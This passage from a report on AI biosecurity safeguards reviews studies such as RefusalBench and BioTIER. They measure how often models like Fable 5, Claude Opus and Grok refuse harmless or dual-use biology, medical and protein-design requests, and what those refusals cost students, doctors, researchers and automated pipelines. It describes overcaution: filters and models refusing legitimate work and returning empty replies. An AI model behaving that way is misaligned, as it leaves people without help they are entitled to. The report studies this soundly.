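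None of this looks much like weapons work. Okonkwo and colleagues could not see inside the system, so they don't say whether the biology classifier caused the refusals. They contrast the refusal rates they measured with Anthropic's figure of under 5%, but both can be true because most sessions have nothing to do with medicine.

The researchers also found no sign of the promised fallback to another model. They used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, which lets other software use a model, and every refusal listed Fable 5 as the responding model. Most of the refusals they closely examined contained no text. People using Anthropic's own apps may have fared better, because those apps switch models automatically.

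These results predate the August revision, so they don't show how Fable 5 behaves now. The researchers also asked each question only once. The study is still good evidence of the burden a very broad safety margin imposed in its first weeks, and of how little an average over all sessions revealed about that burden.

### Refusing the right requests

A high refusal rate is a problem only if the model refuses the wrong things. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to separate mistaken refusals from justified ones with 47 sets of protein-design requests. Each set describes the same job for three proteins: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a hazardous germ, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled germs. If a model refuses only the third request, the wording of the job can't be the reason.

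They put all 141 requests to 19 models, five times each. The models' overall refusal rates ran from under 1% to about 95%, but the researchers argue that such rates are a bad way to rank them. They prefer a measure called Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of highest-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses every request or none of them has a *J* of 0. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate, at about 95%. Because the three risk levels contain equal numbers of requests, it must have refused at least 85% of the harmless ones, so its *J* can't be above about 0.15. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but had the best *J*, at 0.79.

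A model can also get worse on this measure while appearing stricter. Claude Opus 4.7's *J* was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting the highest-risk requests. Nearly all of the Claude models' refusals contained the same standard reason, which suggests that they were produced by a filter in front of the model, not by the model's own assessment of each request. This fits the July benchmark of hidden hazards, in which filters produced most refusals.

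Weidener and colleagues set the risk level by the germ or toxin involved and kept a legitimate research purpose in every version of the task, so a model can raise its *J* by refusing legitimate work. Designing a protein that sticks to a toxin, for example, can be the first step towards an antidote, and a scientist doing that work would see a refusal as a setback. *J* also ignores partial answers, which half of the 18 leading models often gave to the highest-risk requests.

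The researchers work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and are interested in AI systems that run a whole research project as a chain of steps. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but in an automated chain one refusal can stop the whole project. At the invented refusal rate of 2.5% per request, a chain of 40 requests would have about a 36% chance of finishing without a refusal, assuming each refusal is independent of the others. A refusal rate that a chemist finds irritating could therefore make automated research impractical.

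### Harmless questions close to the boundary

Meta used BioTIER to test whether its models refuse dangerous biology questions. The benchmark also has a second half, which checks whether models answer harmless ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe how 15 experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers by risk:

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
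|---|---|---|
| Narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Almost nobody |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

The third tier includes ordinary biology and harmless questions about subjects such as biosafety and bioweapons in general. The researchers included these questions to find out where each model starts refusing.

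Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but many of those models would answer nearly anything. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, refused only 5.6% of the prompts in the two hazardous tiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most hazardous prompts, at 96.4%, but also answered the fewest harmless ones, at 76.3%. Its mistakes clustered near the boundary between harmless and hazardous prompts, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat a plainly harmless question, such as one on photosynthesis.

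The kinds of questions the Claude models refuse may hurt students more than the refusal rate alone. Marshall and colleagues found that these models were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, and students mostly ask conceptual questions. OpenAI's policy of explaining without giving instructions would allow answers to most of those questions.

A developer can sometimes tighten a safeguard without blocking more harmless questions. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of hazardous prompts when retested in July, up from 45.5%, while its score on harmless prompts barely changed. SecureBio calls over-refusal a minority failure among general-access models.

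By the autumn, that minority included one of the most capable models. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October. A week later it answered 56.7%, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. The change came from fewer blocks by the surrounding system, so Anthropic had probably adjusted a classifier. Grok 4.7 answered nearly all the harmless prompts throughout, but its refusal rate on the hazardous ones fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later.

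By RefusalBench's measure, Grok 4.7 would now do better than Opus 5.5, with a *J* of about 0.78 against 0.56. But *J* treats a missed hazard and a blocked harmless question as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. If one in a million questions near the boundary were malicious (an invented figure), Opus's settings would block about two million more harmless questions than Grok's for each additional malicious one they stopped. Someone who thinks a single dangerous answer is a billion times as bad as a blocked question would readily accept that, but someone who thinks most dangerous answers cause no harm might not.

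BioTIER also doesn't measure an important burden on researchers. It counts refusing a middle-tier prompt as correct for any unverified user, so a model could score perfectly while denying everyday research help to a virologist who hasn't been through a verification programme. All its prompts concern biology. SecureBio plans to add chemistry, but for now chemists can only guess how often models will refuse their requests, based on tests in medicine, virology and protein design.

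### Refusal, fallback and waiting for verification

How much someone loses from a refusal depends mostly on their next best source. A student can open a pharmacology textbook, and a toxicologist at a large company can ask a colleague. Several open-weight models will answer questions that Claude refuses. People lose the most on hard problems where the strongest models are much better than any other source, and few people outside research have such problems.

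Users usually lose less when a refused question goes to a fallback model. The July results on Fable 5 let us estimate how much less, because Opus 4.8, its fallback at the time, took the same tests. Fable 5 refused 222 of the licensing questions and got 36 wrong. All three other models, including Opus 4.8, correctly answered 215 of these 258. Fable 5 got at most 36 of those 215 wrong, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered at least 179 (81%) of the 222 that Fable 5 refused. A student who reached the weaker model would therefore have lost little.

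Specialists would have lost more. On the exam questions with images, Opus 4.8 was right 62.3% of the time, while Fable 5 was right on 80.2% of those it answered. The gap might be smaller on the questions Fable 5 refused, but a doctor would be unwise to assume so. A wrong answer from a weaker model can also waste more time than a refusal, because it can keep the user from looking for a better one. Users can't tell from Anthropic's label on the answer whether the stronger model would have answered differently.

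Verification takes most of its effort at the start, so it suits long-term work best. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher loses 100 minutes a week to blocked questions, and that applying for access takes ten hours of work and then four weeks of waiting. Once approved, the researcher would recover the ten hours in six weeks. That is well worth it for a permanent laboratory. But the wait alone would take up a third of a student's twelve-week project, and a student with an exam on Friday would not get access in time.

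Doctors can have even less time. Opus 4.8 included the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions in 57% of the rare-disease cases, which might give a hospital without a specialist a starting point for diagnosis. A doctor treating a sick infant could use that list today, but in four weeks it would be too late, so in medicine a working fallback is far more useful than an application form.

Some people have none of these options. Software that uses a model through an API may get an empty reply where a person would get a fallback model, unless its developers have set up a fallback themselves. An industrial chemist may find that the available programmes are for the life sciences. The independent chemist who tests local water supplies has no institution to apply through and may not have a computer powerful enough to run a good open-weight model. If the fallback model also blocks the question, this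 chemist has to work out the answer alone or leave the water untested.
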